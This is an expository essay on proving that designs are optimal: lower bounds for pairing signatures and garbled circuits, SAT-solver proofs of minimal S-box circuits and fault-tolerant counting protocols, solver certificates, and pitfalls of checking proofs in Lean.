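Verification takes three pairings. The last involves only the key and a public constant, so the verifier can store it, and the scheme reaches the bound. Anyone can also rerandomize a signature, turning it into a fresh-looking one, by raising R to a random power a and S to the power 1/a, since r·s stays the same. In anonymous protocols, a user can then reveal one of the two elements without giving away the original signature. Previous schemes with rerandomizable signatures needed three pairings that couldn't be precomputed. One scheme without this property had already reached the bound.

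One main reason Type III schemes currently run faster is that a Type II verifier must also test whether the signature elements belong to the right group, and this test takes much longer in Type II than in Type III. Barthe and colleagues translated their new scheme to Type III, where it needs a third signature element and three pairings that depend on the signature or message. By these counts, it looks worse than the Type II original. The theorem doesn't cover Type III, nor does it rule out a Type II scheme with longer keys or signatures that needs only two pairings.

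### From a few signatures to any number

The proofs and attacks in this search came from an extended version of the Generic Group Analyzer. *Automated Analysis of Cryptographic Assumptions in Generic Group Models* (Barthe, Fagerholm and colleagues, 2014) introduced the original tool, which takes a hardness assumption and returns either a proof in the generic group model or an algebraic attack.

For signatures, an attack combines the available elements into a valid signature on a new message. In the scheme with r·s = v·m + w, an attacker who has seen no signatures knows only H in the second group, so the forged message and signature can hide only constants a, b and c that the attacker chose. The forgery would have to satisfy b·c = v·a + w for all v and w, which is impossible because w appears only on the right. Each signature the attacker requests adds elements to combine, and so more unknown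 coefficients. Any solution to the resulting equations is an attack, and showing that there is none proves that no attack of this kind exists.

The tool must be given the number of requests in advance and runs efficiently only when that number is small. In the 2015 search, a "proof" showed security against an attacker who requests at least two signatures. This can be much weaker than full security. For example, a message m can be authenticated with the tag a + b·m modulo a large prime, where a and b are secret. One tag doesn't help an attacker predict the tag of another message, but two tags reveal both secrets. A tool limited to one request would accept this scheme.

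The standard definition sets no fixed limit on the number of requests. Barthe and colleagues therefore proved by hand that the three-pairing scheme is secure under that definition, and did the same for the two-pairing scheme against random messages. An attack that uses two requests remains an attack when more are allowed, so only the tool's positive results needed strengthening.

Ambrona, Barthe and Schmidt (2016) automated the stronger proof for many constructions in *Automated Unbounded Analysis of Cryptographic Constructions in the Generic Group Model*. Their tool translates a security definition into formulas that describe how an attacker could win with any number of requests, then tries to show that the formulas have no solution. Each signature contains its own random number, so an argument about the coefficient of one such number can apply to all of them. With this tool, a search can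 establish achievability under the usual definition without a handwritten proof for every candidate.

*Automated Analysis of Cryptographic Constructions* (Ambrona Castellanos, 2018) extended the approach to attribute-based encryption, where a user's attributes determine which ciphertexts they can read. The proof there has to show that attackers can't tell two encryptions apart, rather than that no forgery exists.

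### Garbled circuits

A correct converse can lose much of its practical importance when someone finds a more efficient scheme outside the class it covers. This happened with garbled circuits, which let two people compute a function of their private inputs without revealing those inputs to each other. For example, they could find out who earns more without revealing either salary.

One person, the garbler, gives each wire of a circuit two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. Each label has κ bits, usually 128. The other person, the evaluator, receives one label for each input wire and some data for each gate. That data lets the evaluator turn two input labels into the correct output label without learning which bits the labels stand for. The computation is fast, so sending the data is usually the bottleneck, and the objective is to minimize the number of bits sent per gate.

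The classical construction uses four ciphertexts of κ bits per gate. According to *Two Halves Make a Whole* (Zahur, Rosulek and Evans, 2015), the best previous methods needed two ciphertexts for an AND gate and none for an XOR gate, but nobody could use both in the same circuit. Most implementations used no ciphertexts for XOR gates, which meant using three for each AND gate.

To make XOR free, the garbler picks a secret string Δ and makes the two labels on every wire differ by exactly Δ. If the input labels are A₀ and A₁ = A₀ + Δ on one wire and B₀ and B₁ = B₀ + Δ on the other, where + adds bit by bit, the evaluator just adds the two labels. When the inputs are equal, the result is A₀ + B₀ either way, because the two copies of Δ cancel. When they differ, the result is A₀ + B₀ + Δ. (This assumes that the subscripts are the actual input bits.)

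Zahur and colleagues' scheme, known as half-gates, keeps XOR free and uses two ciphertexts, X and Y, for an AND gate. For AND gates the subscripts are public "colour bits", and only the garbler knows which colour means true. The evaluator applies a hash function h to each label separately. If A₁ and B₀ are the labels that mean true, and C is the output label for false, the garbler has to satisfy four equations:

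- With A₀ and B₀: C = h(A₀) + h(B₀)
- With A₀ and B₁: C = h(A₀) + h(B₁) + Y + A₀
- With A₁ and B₀: C + Δ = h(A₁) + h(B₀) + X
- With A₁ and B₁: C = h(A₁) + h(B₁) + X + Y + A₁

The garbler controls only C, X and Y, which are three unknowns in four equations. The equations can still be solved because any three of them imply the fourth. If we add all four, everything on the left cancels except Δ. On the right, each hash value appears twice and cancels, as do X and Y, leaving A₀ + A₁, which equals Δ.

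Zahur and colleagues also proved that no linear garbling scheme can use fewer than 2κ bits for an AND gate. In a linear scheme, the evaluator queries a hash function, then adds up input labels, ciphertexts and hash values, with coefficients that depend only on the colour bits. Zahur and colleagues called half-gates optimal "for a large class of garbling schemes encompassing all known practical garbling techniques".

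### A cheaper scheme outside the class

Other researchers soon found ways to garble an AND gate with only about κ bits, but their methods worked for a single gate in isolation. The input labels needed a special structure that the output labels lacked, so the output of one gate couldn't serve as the input of the next.

*Three Halves Make a Whole?*, by Rosulek and Roy (2021), presented a scheme that works for whole circuits, needs 1.5κ + 5 bits per AND gate, and keeps XOR free. Rosulek had also co-written the proof of the 2κ bound.

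The new scheme splits the output label into two halves and computes each with a different sum. It also hashes A + B, in addition to A and B separately. Because all labels differ by the same Δ, A₀ + B₀ equals A₁ + B₁, and A₀ + B₁ equals A₁ + B₀. The evaluator uses these hash values, each κ/2 bits long:

| Labels held | Hash values in the left half | Hash values in the right half |
|---|---|---|
| A₀ and B₀ | h(A₀), h(A₀ + B₀) | h(B₀), h(A₀ + B₀) |
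| A₀ and B₁ | h(A₀), h(A₀ + B₁) | h(B₁), h(A₀ + B₁) |
| A₁ and B₀ | h(A₁), h(A₀ + B₁) | h(B₀), h(A₀ + B₁) |
| A₁ and B₁ | h(A₁), h(A₀ + B₀) | h(B₁), h(A₀ + B₀) |

The saving comes from which equations use which hash values. Half-gates has four hash values, and each equation uses exactly two. If you list the equations that use each hash value and add the four lists, each equation appears twice and cancels, so one list follows from the other three. The garbler needs one adjustable quantity for each of those three, and these are the output label and two ciphertexts.

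The new scheme has eight equations and six hash values, and again each equation uses exactly two hash values. Five of the six lists are independent, so the garbler needs five adjustable quantities of κ/2 bits each. Two are the halves of the output label, and the other three are ciphertexts, which total 1.5κ bits.

The equations must also include pieces of the input labels, and no fixed choice of pieces works for every position of the "true" output. The garbler therefore chooses the pieces partly at random and sends encrypted instructions for adding them. The evaluator can decrypt only the instructions for the labels it has. Those instructions look random, so they don't reveal the gate's secret layout. The encrypted instructions add the remaining five bits.

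The 2κ proof assumes that the evaluator computes the output as a single sum of whole labels, with coefficients fixed by the colour bits. Rosulek and Roy dropped both conditions, so their scheme doesn't contradict the theorem. With 128-bit labels, their scheme uses 197 bits per AND gate instead of 256, a 23 percent reduction.

The scheme's smaller gates need more computation. The garbler makes up to six hash calls per AND gate instead of four, and the evaluator makes up to three instead of two. Rosulek and Roy estimate that one laptop core could produce about 400 megabytes of garbled data per second, compared with about 850 for half-gates. Since 400 megabytes per second is more than most networks carry, they expect the smaller gates to save time in most applications. On a very fast connection, half-gates could be quicker.

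### A wider converse

Rosulek and Roy left open whether 1.5κ bits per AND gate is optimal in a broader class of schemes, or whether something like 4κ/3 is possible. In *Lower Bounds for Garbled Circuits from Shannon-Type Information Inequalities*, Januzelli, Rosulek and Roy (2025) proved that an AND gate needs at least 1.5κ bits with free XOR. They also proved that without free XOR, an AND gate needs at least 2κ bits and an XOR gate at least κ bits, and an existing scheme reaches both minimums.

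Their class places no restriction on how the garbler computes the gate's data. It does require that:

- the scheme's security relies only on symmetric-key cryptography, which the proof models as a random function that everyone can query
- the evaluator chooses all hash queries before seeing any answers
- the evaluator knows which other input combinations would lead to each query

According to the conference slides for *Two Garbled Circuit Lower Bounds*, by Januzelli, Rosulek and colleagues, these conditions hold for all known symmetric-key schemes. The slides also list milder assumptions, including that output labels have the same distribution as input labels. That assumption excludes the κ-bit gates that work only in isolation.

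The proof measures labels, hash values and gate data by their entropy, roughly the average number of bits it takes to record them. Correctness and security then become inequalities between entropies. The bound on the one-time pad is a small example. Write E for entropy, M for the message, K for the key and Z for the ciphertext, with a vertical bar meaning "given". Then

E(M) = E(M | Z) ≤ E(K | Z) + E(M | K, Z) = E(K | Z) ≤ E(K).

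The first equality is the secrecy condition that the ciphertext reveals nothing about the message. The term E(M | K, Z) is zero because the key and ciphertext determine the message. The key therefore has at least as much entropy as the message.

A garbled gate involves too many inequalities to combine by hand, so the researchers used a linear-programming solver to find the smallest entropy that the gate's data could have. Their first attempts took too long, but they then proved that only hash queries shared by two input combinations matter, which left fewer variables. As with Delsarte's bound for codes, the program's optimum bounds every scheme in the class.

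Januzelli and colleagues call Rosulek and Roy's scheme optimal, although it uses five bits more than the lower bound. Rosulek and Roy say those five bits can be reduced to three. Xu, Hu and Xu (2025), in *Bitwise Garbling Schemes*, independently reached the same 1.5κ and 2κ bounds for AND gates in a different model.

Xu and colleagues also give a lower bound of 1.75κ for three-input gates and name a AND (b XOR c) as an example that can reach it. But a free XOR followed by Rosulek and Roy's AND gate computes the same function with 1.5κ + 5 bits. The three-input bound therefore can't cover every way of garbling that function, so anyone who cites it has to include the model's definition.

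Garbling schemes that go beyond symmetric-key cryptography can send fewer bits. *BitGC*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, describes one that sends one bit per gate, plus an encrypted seed for the whole circuit. The 1.5κ bound doesn't apply to it. Its security depends on assumptions about lattice problems, and both garbling and evaluation require computing on encrypted data at every gate, which is much slower than a few hash calls.

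### Stating the result

Written out in full, the optimality claim for the scheme of Rosulek and Roy could read:

With free XOR and κ-bit labels, this scheme garbles an AND gate in 1.5κ + 5 bits. No scheme does so in fewer than 1.5κ bits, up to a negligible amount, if it uses only symmetric-key cryptography, its output labels are distributed like its input labels, and its evaluator chooses all hash queries in advance and knows which other inputs share those queries. The 1.5κ + 5-bit scheme is secure if its hash function is circular correlation robust.

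The last condition is roughly that hash values still look random when Δ is part of both the hash's input and what the garbler adds to its output. Researchers had justified this assumption for half-gates only in idealised models. *Securely Instantiating ‘Half Gates’ Garbling in the Standard Model* replaces it with a weaker property that a hash function can have without those models, and shows that this property is also enough for Rosulek and Roy's scheme. The result strengthens achievability but does not affect the converse.

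The claim should also say whether practical rivals belong to the class:

| Lower bound | Schemes it covers | Rivals outside the class |
|---|---|---|
| Three pairings | Type II signatures with one equation, two key elements and two signature elements, under chosen-message attack | Type III signatures, which currently run faster |
| 2κ bits per AND gate | Linear garbling | Rosulek and Roy's scheme, with 1.5κ + 5 bits |
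| 1.5κ bits per AND gate | Symmetric-key garbling with free XOR, under the conditions above | BitGC, with one bit per gate but slower computation |

If a design system produces a scheme that seems to beat one of these bounds, a checker should go through the bound's conditions one at a time. A scheme that violates a condition may be a real advance, as Rosulek and Roy's was. If the scheme meets them all, either it is insecure or the published proof is wrong. For a two-pairing signature scheme, the checker can often find out which by running the matching attack from the proof, since the attacks described above need only one or two signatures.

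## Ruling out every alternative with a solver

Every converse so far has relied on a general argument, such as disjoint balls for codes or an attack that breaks any scheme that uses less than a certain amount of resources. If the design class is finite, a program can sometimes rule out every member without such an argument. There are usually too many members to test one at a time, so researchers describe the whole class with yes/no constraints and give them to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether all the constraints can hold at once.

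For a given cost c, the researcher writes constraints that can all be satisfied if and only if a design of cost at most c exists. Any solution describes such a design. If the solver finds a solution for c and proves that the constraints for c − 1 have none, c is the minimum cost.

One proof at c − 1 covers every lower cost because the constraints allow any cost of at most c − 1. If they fix an exact cost instead, a lower one may still be possible. Suppose an engineer wants the smallest network in which every node has links to exactly three others, and the constraints fix the exact number of nodes. Six nodes work, but five don't, because they would have 15 link ends and every link has two. Four nodes also work if each links to all the others, so ruling out five doesn't prove that six is the minimum. When a lower cost could be possible even though c − 1 is not, each lower cost needs its own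 proof.

### The majority of three bits

In garbled circuits, XOR gates are free and AND gates cost bandwidth, so designers try to use as few AND gates as possible. Take a circuit that outputs the majority of three bits a, b and c:

a XOR ((a XOR b) AND (a XOR c)).

If b or c equals a, one of the inner brackets is 0 and the output is a, which is the majority. If both differ from a, both brackets are 1 and the output is the opposite of a. One AND gate is therefore enough.

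Without AND gates, a circuit of XOR and NOT gates can only add up some of its inputs and perhaps flip the result. Mathematicians call such functions affine. The output is e + f·a + g·b + h·c, where e, f, g and h are unknown bits and 1 + 1 = 0. Four of the eight possible inputs are enough to show that no choice of these bits gives the majority:

- Input 000 requires e = 0
- Input 110 requires e + f + g = 1
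- Input 101 requires e + f + h = 1
- Input 011 requires e + g + h = 1

Each unknown appears an even number of times, so adding the four equations gives 0 = 1. Majority is therefore not affine, and one AND gate is the minimum.

A solver can find the one-gate circuit from a similar description. Thirteen unknown bits determine the wiring, so there are 8,192 possible circuits. Each input of the AND gate takes four bits, three to choose which of a, b and c are added and one to choose whether to flip the sum. The output takes five because it can also use the gate's result. SAT solvers take constraints as clauses, each a list of statements, at least one of which must be true. An AND gate with inputs p and q and output t needs three clauses: "p or not t", "q or not t", and "t or not p or not q". The encoding repeats these clauses for each of the eight combinations of values of a, b and c, with new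 copies of p, q and t but the same wiring bits.

### Circuits for S-boxes

An S-box is a small lookup table that a cipher uses to replace a few bits with others. In *Optimizing S-box Implementations for Several Criteria using SAT Solvers*, Stoffelen (2016) applied this method to 4-bit and 5-bit S-boxes from recent ciphers and proved the minimum number of AND gates for nearly all of them. The exceptions were the S-box of the PRIMATEs ciphers and its inverse. For the PRIMATEs S-box, the solver found a circuit with seven AND gates in under 40 hours and ruled out five. It ran for months on the six-gate case, on a machine with 120 cores and 3 terabytes of memory, without reaching an answer. Stoffelen conjectured that seven was the minimum.

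Zhang and Huang, in *Optimizing S-box Implementations Using SAT Solvers*, proved it by changing the encoding. The older encoding copies the circuit for each row of the lookup table, as in the majority example. Their encoding writes the signal on each wire as a polynomial in the input bits and constrains the coefficients. The two encodings start out equally large, but the new one usually becomes simpler after substitution. In their tests, ruling out circuits with five AND gates for the PRIMATEs S-box took about 34 hours with the old encoding and 142 seconds with the new one.

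In the table below, a single number is a proved minimum. In a range, the upper end is the best known circuit's value and the lower end is the smallest value that no solver has ruled out.

| S-box | AND gates (XOR and NOT free) | All gates, from AND, OR, XOR, NOT | All gates, with NAND, NOR, XNOR too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prøst, 4 bits | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| RECTANGLE, 4 bits | 4 | 11–12 | 11 |
| Minalpher, 4 bits | 5 | 12–17 | 11–14 |
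| Keccak, 5 bits | 5 | 12–13 | 11–13 |
| Ascon, 5 bits | 5 | 12–16 | 12–15 |
| PRIMATEs, 5 bits | 7 | 12–27 | 12–23 |
| PRIMATEs inverse, 5 bits | 7–8 | 12–45 | 12–43 |

The same S-box can therefore have a provably optimal circuit for one objective and only a best-known circuit for another. For Ascon's S-box, a solver can rule out a circuit with four AND gates in less than a second. But nobody has ruled out a circuit with 12 gates in total, and the best known has 15 or 16.

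At these sizes, solvers help more with proving that no better design exists than with finding designs. *A New Tool to Find Lightweight (And, Xor) Implementations* (2026) reports that work with pen and paper matched the AND counts that tools had reached for 4-bit and 5-bit S-boxes, but became impractical at 7 bits. Proofs of optimality also become impractical at about this size, and researchers regard the exact minimum as out of reach for functions of more than six bits. The AES S-box has 8 bits, and its main component is inversion in a field of 256 elements. According to *A compact QUBO encoding of computational logic formulae demonstrated on cryptography constructions* (2024), the best known circuit for that inversion has 32 gates other than XOR, and it is unclear whether fewer would do.

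### Protocols that count despite a faulty node

Solvers can also find the smallest communication protocol for a task. *Synchronous Counting and Computational Algorithm Design* (Dolev, Heljanko and colleagues, 2013) studies a network whose nodes all receive the same clock pulse and must agree on which pulses are odd and which even. The nodes may start in any states, and one may be faulty and send different false information to each of the others. After every pulse, each node reads the states of all nodes and looks up its next state in a table. The goal is to minimize the number of states per node, since fewer states mean simpler hardware.

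The unknowns are the table entries. The constraints require that, whichever node is faulty and whatever it sends, the working nodes alternate correctly after at most t rounds. The limit t can be set high enough to include even the slowest protocols. With n nodes and s states, the n − 1 working nodes have s^(n−1) combinations of states, two of which are correct. A protocol that always settles can't reach the same incorrect combination twice, because the faulty node could then repeat the loop forever, so it must settle within s^(n−1) − 2 rounds.

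Earlier theoretical work had shown that tolerating one fault requires at least four nodes. For four nodes, Dolev and colleagues found a three-state protocol that settles within seven rounds. They also showed that no two-state protocol works, so three states is optimal. For five nodes, they again ruled out every two-state protocol. That search covers about 10^48 protocols, and the faster of two standard solvers typically finished it in 25 minutes. The constraints allowed protocols 79 rounds to settle, though 14 would have been enough to cover every two-state protocol. For six or more nodes, two states are enough, and no protocol works with only one.

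The researchers also proved that any such protocol can be extended to one more node without adding states or rounds. A two-state protocol for four nodes would therefore give one for five, so ruling one out for five nodes confirms that none exists for four.

Checking the three-state protocol is much easier than finding it. The three working nodes have 27 combinations of states. A short program links each combination to every one the faulty node could cause next, and confirms that the only loop alternates between all zeros and all ones. Solvers can handle only small cases directly, so for larger numbers of faults, *Towards Optimal Synchronous Counting* (2015) uses a recursive construction that turns small protocols into more resilient ones.

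### Certificates of impossibility

A solution speaks for itself, but a bare verdict of "impossible" requires trust in a large and heavily optimized program. Modern solvers can therefore write down their deductions as a certificate. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives an example with four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate adds two clauses. Clause 5 is just "x". It follows from clauses 1 and 2, because if x were false, clause 1 would force y to be true, which would violate clause 2. Clause 6 is empty, and an empty clause can never hold because a clause needs at least one true statement. It follows because clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and clause 4 then fails. The four original clauses therefore can't all hold.

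A DRAT certificate lists only the new clauses, so the checker has to search for the older ones that produce each contradiction. An LRAT certificate also gives the numbers of those older clauses in order, here 1, 2 for the first step and 5, 3, 4 for the second. An LRAT checker does no searching, so it can be a small program. Researchers have proved several such checkers correct with proof assistants, which the next section describes.

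*Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), which introduced LRAT, proposes two stages. A fast, unverified program converts the solver's DRAT output into LRAT, and a verified checker replays the result against the original constraints. Nobody has to trust the converter, because the replay fails if it supplies wrong numbers. If the converter happens to repair a flawed proof, the repaired version is still a proof. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that checking an LRAT certificate can now take less time than solving.

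The size of a certificate depends mostly on how many clauses the solver derives. A solver that wrote 2,000 clauses a second, at 100 bytes each, would produce 300 megabytes in a 25-minute run. Hard problems can need far more, and one proof from 2016 filled about 200 terabytes. It showed that any split of the numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups puts some a, b and c with a² + b² = c² in the same group.

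Some certificates contain steps that the checker doesn't verify. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) uses an extension of DRAT that allows "trusted additions", which the search program inserts and the checker accepts as given. Someone who receives such a certificate should count these steps and ask for a separate justification of each kind.

Dolev and colleagues published a compact proof that two states are too few for four nodes, along with a program to check it. Zhang and Huang report their solver's results without certificates, so their claim that seven AND gates is the minimum for PRIMATEs depends on the software having worked correctly. Even a certificate from their solver would not cover the earlier step in which another program, Bosphorus, simplifies the equations and converts them to clauses.

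### Encodings that leave out legal designs

As with bounds on codes, a certificate covers only the constraints as written. If those constraints mistakenly exclude a valid design, the reported minimum may be too high.

Zhang and Huang found such a mistake in Stoffelen's encoding for AND gates, which allows a NOT gate before each AND gate but not at the circuit's outputs. Without AND gates, an output in this encoding can only be a sum of inputs, so the solver would report that even a single NOT requires an AND gate. Zhang and Huang also give a 3-bit S-box that needs two AND gates, but the solver reports that two is impossible. Stoffelen's encoding and their own version of it both fail on this example because they start from the same description of the circuit, so neither is an independent check on the other. Zhang and Huang then allowed NOT gates at the outputs and reran the published AND-gate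 results, all of which held.

Known designs can also expose such mistakes here. The checker plants one by fixing the wiring bits to those of a correct circuit, then confirms that the constraints can still hold. With the 3-bit example, this fails at once because there is no bit to set for the last NOT gate. The planted designs should include unusual ones, such as a circuit with a constant output or one that passes an input straight through. In their faster encoding for total gate count, Zhang and Huang assume that no output equals an input. This is true of the S-boxes they study, but for a function whose outputs are a and (a AND b), the assumption would rule out the obvious one-gate circuit.

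The encoding should also reproduce known optima. Of the 256 functions from three bits to one, 16 are affine and need no AND gate, 112 need one and 128 need two. The flawed encoding would find only eight functions that need none. *Cirbo* (2024) tabulates how many three-output functions have each circuit size, but the rows marked ≤ are unsuitable as reference values.

The opposite mistake, constraints that allow illegal designs, is less dangerous. Stoffelen also looked for circuits with a limited number of gates in each layer, and Zhang and Huang noticed that the solver could return a circuit with too many gates in a layer. Anyone who checks the returned circuit will catch this. An impossibility proof is still valid when the constraints are too loose, because it rules out every legal design as well as some illegal ones.

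### Symmetry

Many designs differ only in labelling. Swapping the two inputs of an AND gate changes the wiring bits but not the circuit, so a solver may exclude the same design many times. Zhang and Huang add one short equation per gate that removes more than half of these duplicates. This is safe because the swapped version of every excluded circuit remains. Any such shortcut needs a similar proof, which must cover all the shortcuts together.

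In Zhang and Huang's encoding for total gate count, each gate draws its inputs from a numbered list of signals. They considered requiring the first input to come earlier in the list than the second, to avoid duplicates, and forbidding an empty second input, to avoid pointless gates. These two rules would have conflicted for NOT gates, which use only the first input. If that input is the newest signal, which is last in the list, no later signal is available to fill the second place. The rules together would have banned inverting the newest signal, so Zhang and Huang dropped the one about empty inputs.

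A checker can test for such errors by solving small cases with and without the symmetry constraints and confirming that the minimum is the same. Another test is to generate every relabelled version of a known design and confirm that at least one satisfies the constraints. DRAT and LRAT also allow a proof to add certain clauses that don't follow from earlier ones but can't remove the last solution, so the certificate itself can sometimes justify the symmetry constraints.

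Requiring the design itself to be symmetric, however, shrinks the design class, as it did for Yeung's 112-word code. Dolev and colleagues also searched for cyclic protocols, in which every node uses the same table, shifted to its own position. For four nodes and three states, this restriction cuts the number of candidates from about 10^154 to 10^38. Within seconds, standard solvers found a cyclic protocol that settles in seven rounds and proved that none settles in six. A non-cyclic protocol might still settle in six, and the researchers see no reason to expect the most efficient protocols to be cyclic.

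### Runs that end without an answer

A solver that reaches its time limit has proved nothing. For the inverse PRIMATEs S-box, Stoffelen found a circuit with ten AND gates, proved that five are too few, and got no answer for six, seven, eight or nine. Zhang and Huang later proved that six are also too few and found a circuit with eight, so treating Stoffelen's unanswered cases as impossible would have wrongly made ten the minimum. Whether seven gates are enough is still open.

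Dolev and colleagues ran each of their methods 100 times per problem, with a limit of four hours. For six nodes, two states and six rounds, neither standard solver found a protocol in any run, although one exists. A different method found it in under 20 minutes in the fastest tenth of its runs. That method guesses a protocol, looks for a case where the protocol fails and adds a constraint to exclude the failure. But it never ruled out the cyclic six-round protocols, which the standard solvers did in seconds.

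The log for each excluded cost should therefore contain an explicit verdict of "unsatisfiable", which means the constraints can't all hold. If the log shows only a timeout, running the same solver at a cost where a design is known to exist helps indicate how strongly the timeout suggests that no design exists. If that run also times out, the solver is too slow for the first timeout to count as evidence.

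Many optimization programs print "optimal" once the best design found is within a set tolerance of the proved bound. With a tolerance of 0.01 percent and a best design of 30,000 gates, a design with three fewer gates could still exist. The remedy is to ask separately whether a design with one fewer gate exists, and to accept "impossible" only with a certificate that another program has replayed.

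## Checking the proof by machine

A solver's certificate applies to a finite list of constraints, but most converses for codes and encryption schemes are written arguments, which people usually check by reading. With a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the author writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language, and the software checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

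The kernel is the part of the software that accepts or rejects a proof, and developers keep it small so that people can inspect it. The rest of the software helps users find proofs, and an AI model may write them. Mistakes in either do no harm as long as the kernel rejects bad proofs. A formal proof is therefore a certificate, like the lists of equations and multipliers described earlier.

When the kernel accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the stated definitions and the stated axioms, which the system takes as true without proof. The definitions may still describe the wrong codes or the wrong attackers, and the theorem may differ from the designer's announced claim. A human reader has to check for these problems and judge whether the theorem is worth having.

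A proof assistant can also help verify the encoding, which is the weakest part of a solver result. Researchers can formally prove that any design of cost at most c would satisfy the constraints, then replay the solver's certificate with a formally verified checker. The first proof would have failed for the S-box encoding that left out NOT gates at the outputs, because the circuits it excluded are counterexamples.

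### Reading the statement

The converse for the four-word code makes a short formal theorem. In Lean, with its main mathematical library, Mathlib, the statement is:

```
theorem at_most_four (C : Finset (Fin 6 → Bool))
    (h : ∀ x ∈ C, ∀ y ∈ C, x ≠ y → 4 ≤ hammingDist x y) :
    C.card ≤ 4
```

The first line introduces C, which can be any finite set of six-bit words. The second is the premise that any two different words x and y in C are at least 4 apart. The third is the conclusion that C has at most four words. A proof would follow, perhaps a very long one, and the kernel can check it for the reader. But the reader still has to look up `hammingDist` and confirm that it counts the places where two words differ.

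Suppose the theorem statement omits the condition `x ≠ y`. The premise must then hold even when x and y are the same word. A word is at distance 0 from itself, so only the empty set satisfies the premise. The kernel still accepts the theorem, even though it now applies only when C has no words. If the statement also required C to contain at least one word, the premises would contradict each other and any conclusion would follow. Lean gives no warning in either case.

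Testing the formal statement against a known design exposes the mistake, as it does with a solver's encoding. The test is a second formal proof, showing that the code 000000, 111100, 110011, 001111 meets the statement's premises. This proof takes a few lines if the statement is correct and is impossible if it is faulty.

A definition can also narrow the design class without the reader noticing. A file might prove that no `Code` of length 16 and distance 6 has more than 128 words. If an earlier line defines a `Code` as a set closed under addition, the theorem holds only for linear codes. The nonlinear Nordstrom–Robinson code has the same length and distance but 256 words. Similarly, a formal proof of the 2κ bound for garbled circuits would be valid today but wouldn't cover Rosulek and Roy's scheme, which needs less communication and isn't linear. Here the checker should ask for a proof that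 the strongest known rival belongs to the class.

Subtraction in Lean can also give unexpected results. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. If someone defined a code as optimal when its size minus the upper bound is 0, the 120-word code from Yeung's project would count as optimal, although the upper bound on its size is 176.

In cryptography, the formal description may specify a protocol that nobody could run. *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) describes a project in which agents based on Claude and GPT translated statements from research papers into Lean. Before attempting a proof, the agents reviewed the statements and, where they could, searched numerically for counterexamples. The project's review caught an AI-written protocol that computed the key as a hash of Alice's and Bob's key strings combined,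 although neither of them had both strings. Lean's type checker would accept this definition, since a hash of two strings is a valid string. A theorem about the secrecy of that key could be correct without establishing anything about achievability. One protection is to define each party's output as a function of that party's own data, so that an author can't write down such a protocol.

Even then, it is safer for the checker to write the final statement from the claim and for the designing system to supply only the proof.

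### Sphere packing in eight dimensions

Lean has checked at least one famous optimality theorem, which gives the largest fraction of eight-dimensional space that equal balls can fill without overlapping. The packing problem is a continuous relative of the coding problem, since the centres of the balls must stay a minimum distance apart, as codewords must. The best packing places the centres on the E8 lattice, a regular arrangement, and fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25.4 percent.

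Maryna Viazovska proved in 2016 that no sphere packing in eight dimensions is denser than the E8 lattice packing. Her proof uses a continuous version of Delsarte's linear-programming bound, in which the certificate is a function instead of a list of multipliers. Any function that meets certain sign conditions gives an upper bound on the density. Mathematicians had already found functions whose bounds were very close to the density of E8, and Viazovska found one whose bound equals it.

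She and Sidharth Hariharan started a project in 2024 to formalize the proof in Lean. The formal proof was complete in February 2026, after Gauss, an AI system from Math, Inc., carried out the final stages.

The main theorem is that the greatest density of any packing in eight dimensions equals the density of the E8 packing, which covers both achievability and the converse. A reader still has to check what "any packing" covers. If the definition allowed only lattices, whose centres form a regular grid, the theorem would be one that Hans Blichfeldt published in 1935. The reader also has to check the definition of density, which must be a limit of the share filled inside larger and larger regions because space is infinite.

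### Axioms, gaps and a clean rebuild

Once the statement is right, the checker has Lean list every axiom that the theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, and any others need an explanation.

One possible extra entry in the list is the mark left by `sorry`, a placeholder for a proof that hasn't been written yet. Lean accepts a theorem that contains it and prints a warning, which is easy to miss in a large project. An author can also declare a new axiom. If a file declares as an axiom that no binary linear code of length 184 with 21 message bits has distance above 72, the LinCodeEvolve code can be proved optimal in one line. The kernel will accept that line, but the axiom will appear in the list.

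The list of axioms won't show an assumption that is a premise of the theorem. For example, a proof of "If the Varshamov–Tenengolts codes are the largest at every length, then this code is optimal" needs no unusual axiom, because the unproved conjecture is part of the statement. This is another reason to read the statement first.

A third kind of extra axiom appears when an author has Lean settle a long calculation by running compiled code, because the kernel would be too slow. The theorem then depends on the compiler and supporting software, which are far larger than the kernel. Faults outside the kernel can make nonsense look verified. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying its usual check marks beside a tiny "proof" of that theorem. The theorem is true, but Andrew Wiles's proof of it is long and hard, and the tiny one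 makes no sense. It exploits a fault in a function that cuts pieces out of strings, which was present in all stable versions up to 4.33.1. The security firm found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method.

After reading the list, the checker rebuilds the whole project from source with the stated versions of Lean and its libraries. The machine should hold none of the author's compiled files, because they may not match the source the checker has just read. The rebuild should take place in a sandbox, because a Lean file can run programs while Lean processes it. Much of Lean's automation relies on this ability, but it also lets an unknown author's code run on the checker's machine.

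That code runs in the same process as the kernel and could interfere with it. The checker therefore exports the proof to a file containing only definitions, theorems and proofs, and has a separate program check it. A tool named comparator does much of this. The checker gives it a trusted copy of the statement, and it confirms that the exported theorem matches that statement, uses only permitted axioms and has a proof that passes the kernel again.

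### Faults in the kernel

The kernel is itself a program, and in the summer of 2026 people found soundness bugs in Lean's kernel, which let it accept false theorems. The usual way to demonstrate such a bug is to prove the statement "False", from which every other statement follows, including the claim that a given design is optimal.

On 22 July, the release notes of Lean (2026) announced a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and there were already cruder ways for such a program to get a false proof accepted. Anyone who exported the proof and used comparator was safe.

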